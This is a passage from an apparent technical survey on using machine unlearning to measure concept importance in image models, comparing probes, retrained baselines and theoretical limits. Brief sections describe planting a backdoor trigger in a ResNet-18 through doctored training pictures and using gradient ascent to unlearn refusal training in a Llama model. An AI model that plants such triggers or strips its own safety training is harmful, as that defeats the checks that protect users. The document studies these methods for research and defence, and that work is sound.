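| Forgetting, same-picture concepts | 0.0% | 55.9% | −10.7 points |
| Forgetting, retain set | 0.0% | 70.9% | +4.3 points |
| All three | 1.2% | 74.6% | +8.0 points |

The bottom row is clearly the best for someone who wants a usable model, but the table shows a problem with using unlearning for attribution. All four versions have forgotten aeroplanes almost completely, yet the effect on the other categories ranges from a large loss to a substantial gain. A measure of how much those categories depend on the concept, if based on this effect, would therefore vary with the loss function. The gain probably comes from extra training on the retained pictures, so a fair control would be a copy of CLIP given the same extra training without the forgetting term.

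Lin and colleagues also prove that subtracting the target concept from a picture's list of numbers lowers the picture's match with the target's name by at least $\alpha W$ and changes its match with another name by at most $\eta W$. Here $W$ is the sum of the removed weights, $\alpha$ is the smallest similarity between the target's name and the removed concepts, and $\eta$ is the largest similarity, positive or negative, between the other name and those concepts. Forgetting is selective when $\eta$ is small. But if the concept is "stripes" and the other name is "zebra", CLIP probably gives the two a high similarity, so the result doesn't rule out a large change in the match with "zebra". The result also applies to the subtraction, not to the network after fine-tuning. ICED's published tests measure how well CLIP forgets whole categories, not how much an attribute such as stripes contributes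 to recognising a zebra.

### Unlearning a group of examples

As a next step for UNI, Choi and colleagues propose unlearning groups of examples that share a concept, which would come closer to measuring that concept's importance. They expect that working at different levels of detail would let researchers audit the features a network has learned.

If this method used the same gradient ascent as UNI, it could rate stripes as important in a network that ignores them. In the earlier two-pixel example, the classifier ignored one pixel, but one step of ascent lowered both weights equally and the confidence fell by 0.24. If the ignored pixel stood for stripes and the other for a mane, forgetting a striped animal would lower the zebra score by the same amount. The loss contains the label "zebra", so ascent weakens anything that supports the label.

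Leaving zebras out of the forget set would avoid this. One could unlearn deckchairs, barcodes and striped shirts, then test the network on zebras. Any fall in the zebra score would have to come from something the network shares between zebras and those objects. As a control, one could unlearn plain deckchairs, blank labels and plain shirts to the same degree. But if the network represents striped fur separately from striped fabric, this design would miss the fur, as would a concept vector fitted to fabric.

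### From a generated image back to its training data

Unlearning can also trace influence in the opposite direction, from a generated picture back to the training pictures responsible for it. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) defines a set of training pictures as influential if a model retrained without them can no longer produce the same image. Retraining to test every possible set is infeasible, so the method makes the model unlearn the generated picture and identifies the training pictures that the model forgets along with it.

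A short calculation shows why the reversal is reasonable. A small step of gradient ascent on a generated image $g$ changes the loss on a training image $x$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(g)$$

A step of ascent on $x$ would change the loss on $g$ by about as much as the same size step on $g$ changes the loss on $x$, because the dot product of the two gradients is the same in either order. So one can unlearn $g$ once and measure the loss on every training picture, instead of unlearning each picture in turn. The approximation holds only for small steps.

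The method outperformed earlier ones in two kinds of test. In the first, the researchers retrained the model without the pictures the method had identified, and the model then failed to generate the original image. This is strong evidence because it tests the definition directly. The second used a public benchmark of customised models. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* also reports that maximising the loss on the generated picture alone makes the model forget unrelated concepts, so the update needs to be constrained. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) continues this work with an emphasis on speed, and cites a similar use of unlearning to find influential training data for language models.

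### Damage to related concepts

Image generators also provide the best evidence on which other concepts are impaired when a model forgets one. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 unlearning methods, including its own, on Stable Diffusion v1.5. After each method had removed a concept, the model generated pictures of that concept, of related concepts and of unrelated ones, and a vision-language model judged whether each picture showed what it should. The original generator scored 0.89. The table gives the results of six methods for Brad Pitt, Lionel Messi, Mickey Mouse and Pikachu.

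| Method | Target forgotten | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDiff | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| UCE | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| CA | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| DUO | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| MACE | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| TILDE | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

George and colleagues ran the same comparison for objects and artistic styles. Related concepts did worse than unrelated ones in 28 of the 33 combinations of method and type of concept.

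TILDE tries to limit this by defining the desired result before choosing an update. If the original model produces image $x$ for prompt $y$ with probability $p(x \mid y)$, the new model should produce it with probability proportional to

$$p(x \mid y)\,e^{-E(x)}$$

where $E(x)$ grows with the evidence that $x$ shows the forbidden concept, as measured by CLIP. Suppose a request for a striped animal gives zebras 60% of the time, tigers 30% and tabby cats 10%, and the penalty multiplies the zebras' share by 0.01. After rescaling, zebras make up 1.5%, tigers 74% and cats 25%, so tigers are still three times as common as cats.

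The penalty applies only above a threshold, which proved essential. When George and colleagues removed Pikachu without the threshold, the score for related characters was 0.08. With the threshold it was 0.76, and it rose to 0.84 when they added prompts for related characters to the training.

These results show a weakness in the zebra calculation, which used an unrelated concept to estimate the damage. DUO scores 0.03 below the original generator on unrelated concepts and 0.43 below it on related ones, assuming that the original did equally well on both. An unrelated control would therefore miss nearly all of the damage to concepts close to the target. Some of that loss may be legitimate, since a generator retrained without pictures of Pikachu might also be worse at drawing similar characters. Separating the legitimate loss from the rest would require a comparison with retrained models, which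 George and colleagues' main results include only for artistic styles.

A control concept related to stripes, such as spots, would be stricter. Forgetting spots might lower the invented zebra probability to 0.65, compared with 0.80 for teapots, which leaves only 0.10 of the drop specific to stripes. Manes would be a worse choice because the network may use them to recognise zebras, and the control would then subtract part of a real effect. Using both spots and teapots as controls would give a range of 0.10 to 0.25 for the importance of stripes.

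## Does unlearning remove a concept or only hide it?

Most studies of unlearning check whether a concept is gone by looking at the model's outputs. A network made to forget aeroplanes passes if it no longer labels any picture "airplane", but its earlier layers may still represent aeroplanes.

### Forgetting in the last layer

Gao, Unal and colleagues looked for such remains in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and made them forget one of the ten categories, repeating this for each category. SalUn, one of the methods they tested, gives the pictures to be forgotten random wrong labels and trains the network on them, changing only the weights with the largest gradients on those pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten category fell to 0%, while accuracy on the other nine fell from 94.0% to 93.2%. They then froze the network and trained a linear probe on its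 last hidden layer, using labelled pictures of all ten categories. The probe recognised 92.6% of the forgotten category's test pictures, compared with 94.0% for the original network.

Their explanation starts from neural collapse. Late in training, the activations of all the pictures in a category gather around a single point, the category's mean. The final layer has one list of weights for each category, and these weights come to point in the same direction as that mean. Suppose the categories are zebra, horse and cow, and their means are arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. A typical zebra picture then scores 1 for "zebra" and −0.5 for each of the others. If we replace the zebra weights with −0.8 times the zebra mean, the same picture scores −0.8 for "zebra", and the network classifies it as a horse or a cow. A typical horse picture still scores 1 for "horse" and only 0.4 for "zebra",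 so pictures in the other categories are still classified correctly. The activations of the zebra pictures are still clustered around their mean, so a new probe can easily identify them.

Gao and colleagues call this a misalignment between features and classifier. They prove that if the categories have collapsed and their means stay fixed, gradient ascent on one category combined with descent on the rest leaves that category's weights pointing directly away from its mean. Fixing the means rules out any change in the hidden layers, so the proof shows only that changing the last layer can be enough for forgetting. Their measurements are better evidence that forgetting mostly happens there. After unlearning, the weights still matched the mean for every category except the forgotten one. When SalUn could change only the last layer, accuracy was again 0% on the forgotten category, and 93.4% on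 the rest.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in two-layer networks small enough to read directly. The networks decide whether a logical formula is true, and their first-layer weights show which clauses each neuron detects. Gradient ascent stopped the networks from recognising one clause, but the weights for that clause still pointed in almost exactly their original direction. Further training often restores a forgotten concept quickly, which also suggests that much of it remained.

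The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose is to stop the last layer from doing the forgetting. At the start of each pass through the data, their method sets every category's weights to that category's current mean and freezes them. The network can then lower the forgotten category's score only by moving the activations. The results on CIFAR-10 are mixed:

| Method | Output accuracy on the forgotten category, with remedy | Probe accuracy, without remedy | Probe accuracy, with remedy |
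|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 78.1% | 92.6% | 84.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 54.5% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| SCRUB | 33.8% | 74.8% | 60.7% |
| UNSIR | 12.9% | 85.3% | 31.2% |

UNSIR uses specially designed noise to damage what the network has learned about a category, then repairs the rest of the network. With UNSIR, the remedy removed a great deal of information and left 91.8% accuracy on the other categories. With SalUn, the network still recognised most of the pictures it was supposed to forget. The remedy brings the output and the hidden layer closer together, but it doesn't guarantee forgetting in either.

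### Networks that never saw the category

A probe's success is hard to interpret without a comparison to a network never trained on the category, so Gao and colleagues retrained networks from scratch without it. These networks cannot give the missing label, so their output accuracy on it is 0%. The probe still recognised 77.4% of the category's pictures on CIFAR-10 and 85.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The CIFAR-100 figure was higher than both the 77.8% it reached after SalUn and the 75.0% it reached on the original network.

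The probable reason is that features learned for one category are useful for others. A network trained without aeroplanes still learns about wings from birds and metal surfaces from cars, and a probe trained on labelled aeroplane pictures can combine these features. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) found in *Forgotten but Recognizable* that the effect is stronger in more accurate networks. In one CIFAR-100 comparison, a probe recognised 75.5% of the missing categories' pictures from a retrained network's activations, but only 4.6% from an untrained network's. The probe therefore depends on features learned in training, even though that training did not include the missing categories.

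Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) had already found a hint of this in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, where they asked which training pictures a network learns a concept from. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted probes for two concepts: snakes, and boundaries between finely and coarsely textured regions. They ranked the pictures by their importance to the probes using TRAK, a method that estimates each training picture's influence on a prediction. They then removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pictures, retrained the networks and fitted the probes again. The probes were as accurate as before, even when the 10,000 top-ranked pictures, about 8% of the training set, had been removed.

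Konz and colleagues conclude that a concept's location in the network does not depend on a few special pictures, and that the network learns about the concept from a wide range of examples. But the retraining experiment tested only the layer where both concepts had been clearest, and the test for texture boundaries used just 20 pictures, too few to detect a small change. The probes were also trained on the same pictures as before, including those of snakes. The retrained networks may have learned less about snakes and still supplied general features from which a probe could learn to recognise them.

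### Three standards of removal

A network can therefore have "no stripes" in at least three senses, and each gives an attribution score a different meaning.

| Standard | When the concept counts as removed | What a fall in the "zebra" score would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on | The network matches one retrained without the concept's pictures | How much striped pictures helped the network learn to recognise zebras |
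| Not decodable | No probe of a chosen kind can read the concept from a chosen layer | How much the prediction depends on anything in that layer that reveals stripes |
| Not used | The output no longer responds to the concept | How much this network relies on stripes for this prediction |

A retrained network meets the "never trained on" standard but can still fail "not decodable" by a wide margin. A network that has lost its "zebra" output no longer uses its knowledge of zebras to give that label, so it meets "not used" but fails the other two standards. Elazar and colleagues measured the difference between "not decodable" and "not used" in BERT, as the difference between encoded and used information.

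"Never trained on" is also hard to apply to a concept such as stripes, because it means retraining without any examples of the concept. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* acknowledges that listing every example may be impossible in practice.

In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 by training it on doctored pictures, so that a small trigger made it give the answer an attacker chose. They assumed the defender had an incomplete list, containing only 10% of the doctored pictures. After retraining without those, the attack still worked 76–100% of the time, because the network learned the trigger from the other 90%. Editing a single layer cut the success rate to 1.5–7.8%, but probes still found the trigger in earlier layers. Retraining therefore removed the influence of the known pictures but not the concept,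 and the edit mostly stopped the concept from affecting the output while leaving it in the network.

*SCOPE* (2026) formalises "not decodable" as the requirement that, when a network has to forget several categories, no linear probe can tell them apart better than chance. Cai and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a forgotten category should be both unrecognisable, meaning that a newly trained probe can't identify its pictures, and undetectable, meaning that a classifier can't even tell that a picture belongs to one of the forgotten categories. Their method, ERASE, leaves the weights unchanged and edits the activations of every picture that the network assigns to a forgotten category. It picks one of the remaining categories at random and shifts the activations to match that category's average and spread.

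In the version that stores these statistics in advance, a linear probe recognised 0.04% of the forgotten pictures and a small neural network 0.09%, averaged over 21 settings. After LEACE, which only makes the averages equal, the small neural network still recognised 71.0%. ERASE shows that a concept can be made unreadable, but it gives the edited zebra the activations of another category, such as a cow or a teapot. An attribution based on the change in score would therefore show how zebras differ from that category, rather than what the picture would score with only its stripes removed.

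### Comparing hidden layers with retrained networks

If probes succeed even on retrained networks, a probe score of zero is the wrong target for unlearning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend training several networks without the forget set, from different random starts, and measuring how well a probe does at each layer. An unlearned network's scores should fall within the range of scores from these networks. A score above that range suggests that the method hid the information, and a score below it means that the method erased more than retraining would.

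*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind with ten retrained networks. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar two networks' activations are. CKA compares which pictures each network places close together and which far apart, and equals 1 when the two patterns match. An eleventh retrained network, held back as a check, had an average CKA of 0.800 with the other ten on the forgotten pictures. The table compares this network with three unlearned networks that had stopped recognising the forgotten CIFAR-10 category. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere. SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forgotten pictures, and POUR-P projects the category out of the last hidden layer.

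| Network | Output accuracy on the forgotten category | Probe accuracy on it | Similarity to retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.580 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 45.1% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 46.0% | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0.0% | 70.2% | 0.603 |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 83.4% | 0.627 |

SCRUB ended up less similar to the retrained networks than the original network had been, but its probe results were almost indistinguishable from theirs. The three methods rank in opposite orders on the two tests, so passing one test is not enough to show that an unlearned network matches a retrained one.

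Probe results also depend heavily on the probe. Three studies retrained a ResNet-18 without one CIFAR-10 category, and their probes recognised that category 45%, 77% and 92% of the time. Yong and colleagues, who reported the lowest figure, may have undertrained their probe, since they used only ten passes at a low learning rate. Anyone claiming that a concept is "not decodable" therefore has to specify how thoroughly they tried to decode it.

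Outputs also cannot show whether a concept has been removed or only hidden. Yong and colleagues prove that two networks can give identical outputs with different activations. Suppose a retrained network's scores depend only on the first of two neurons. If we add 5 to the second neuron for every forgotten picture, the scores stay the same, but a probe can now easily pick out those pictures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the argument to a network whose hidden layer contains a complete copy of the original's features, connected to the output by weights of zero. No test of the outputs would detect the copy.

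Yong and colleagues compared the direction in which unlearning moved the average activations with the direction in which retraining moved them. For SCRUB, the two directions nearly agreed on the forgotten pictures, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. On the pictures to keep, the similarity was −0.28, compared with 0.54 for the held-back retrained network. If someone unlearns deckchairs and barcodes to find out how much stripes matter for zebras, the zebras are among the pictures to keep, so the attribution score would rest on the pictures for which unlearning resembled retraining least.

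### Why training order matters

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that one large group of methods, called local unlearning, cannot match retraining in every case, whatever settings are chosen. Local methods use only gradients computed on the forget set, and plain gradient ascent is the simplest example. Many networks learn from one dataset and then another, and two networks that learn from the same datasets in opposite orders end up with different weights. A local method uses the same forget set in both cases and has no information about the order.

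The proof uses ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large changes to its weights. Each stage minimises

$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \mu\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the correct outputs, and $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ the weights from the previous stage. A model with a single weight is enough to show the problem. Let dataset A contain one example with input 1 and output 1, let dataset B contain one with input 1 and output 0, and let $\mu = 1$. Starting from $\theta = 0$, training on A gives 0.5, and training on B afterwards brings the weight down to 0.25. In the opposite order, B leaves the weight at 0 and A then raises it to 0.5. A model retrained without A has a weight of 0, so that is the target for unlearning A.

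With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient ascent on A increases the distance between $\theta$ and 1 by 10%. The model that started at 0.25 reaches the target after about three steps, when the other is still at 0.33. The second model needs about seven steps, and by then the first has overshot to −0.46. Both models pass through the target, but there is no way to tell from the forget set when to stop.

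In general, the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta\theta_t = \Bigl(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U\Bigr)^{t}\,\Delta\theta_0$$

where $X_U$ holds the $k$ forgotten inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\eta$ is the step size. Any difference along the directions of the forgotten inputs grows exponentially. Yu and colleagues prove that the two models' predictions eventually move further apart than any fixed tolerance allows, so at least one of them must be far from the retrained model.

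The theorem covers linear models and may need many steps to take effect, but their experiments with language models found large differences within one pass through the forget set. They trained each model on the same four datasets, changing only the position of a safety dataset that taught it to refuse certain requests, and then unlearned that dataset. With gradient ascent on a Llama model of about one billion parameters, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 0.18 if the safety data had come last and by 5.3 to 7.9 if they had come earlier. An importance score based on this procedure would partly measure when the model learned something.

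The theorem does not cover methods that also use the retain set, such as SCRUB and SalUn. Training an image classifier in one stage on shuffled pictures also avoids the problem of order, but many classifiers learn in stages. For example, Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100.

Exact removal is possible for simpler models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix the features in advance and fit only the last layer, using a formula that depends on the training pictures through two sums. To delete a picture, they subtract its terms from the sums and solve the formula again. The result matched retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 deletion requests. The model classified only 49% of CIFAR-10 correctly with hand-designed filters. It reached 98% with features from a large pretrained network, but deletion then didn't affect anything that network had learned.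 For attribution, this method shows exactly how the last layer would have turned out without certain pictures. It can't explain where the features came from, because those pictures had no part in shaping them.

### Which features carried the concept?

The weights that unlearning changes may not show where a concept is stored. SalUn selects the weights that are supposed to matter most for the forgotten category. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues compared this selection with an equally large random one and with no selection. On CIFAR-10, output accuracy on the forgotten category was 0% in all three cases, and the probe results differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The weights SalUn selected for two different categories also overlapped about as much as the weights selected for one category overlapped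 with those selected using the pictures to keep.

About 92% of the squared gradient for the forget set lay in the last two blocks of the network and the final layer. The gradient for the pictures to keep was distributed in much the same way, so the pattern is not specific to what the network has to forget. Habbati and colleagues then froze the last block and the final layer, so unlearning could change only the earlier blocks. Output accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%. The probe recognised 96.8% of the forgotten pictures, compared with 98.0% after ordinary SalUn and 91.8% for a retrained network.

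Changing only the final layer can thus stop a network from giving a label, as Gao and colleagues found, but so can changing only earlier layers. We therefore can't infer where the concept was in the network from which layers a successful unlearning method changed.

Whether unlearning removes a concept or only hides it affects the attribution score. Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons, for stripes, orange fur and a mane. The tiger score is stripes plus orange fur, and the zebra score is stripes plus mane, so a picture of a zebra that sets stripes and mane to 1 has a zebra score of 2. One way to forget tigers is to reverse the signs of the tiger weights in the final layer. The zebra score stays at 2, so what the network learned from tigers appears to contribute nothing to it. Another way is to change an earlier layer so that the neurons for stripes and orange fur no longer respond.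 This also removes the tiger score, but the zebra score falls to 1, so half of it appears to depend on what the network learned from tigers. Both versions would pass a test of whether the network has stopped recognising tigers.

Unlearning methods that protect the retain set favour the version that leaves zebras alone, because their loss penalises any harm to the retained pictures, which include zebras. But the harm to zebras is the effect we need to measure for attribution, and this protection pushes it towards zero. A control for general damage, like the one in FUR, can't restore an effect that the training has suppressed.

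Output-level forgetting is still enough to test only whether the final layer uses a concept, even if a probe can find the concept in the activations. If the final layer stops responding to stripes and nothing else changes, the fall in the zebra score shows how much that response contributed. It doesn't identify which earlier features produced the stripes signal. To find those, one can ablate candidate features in the original network one layer at a time, and measure the stripes signal and the zebra score after each ablation.
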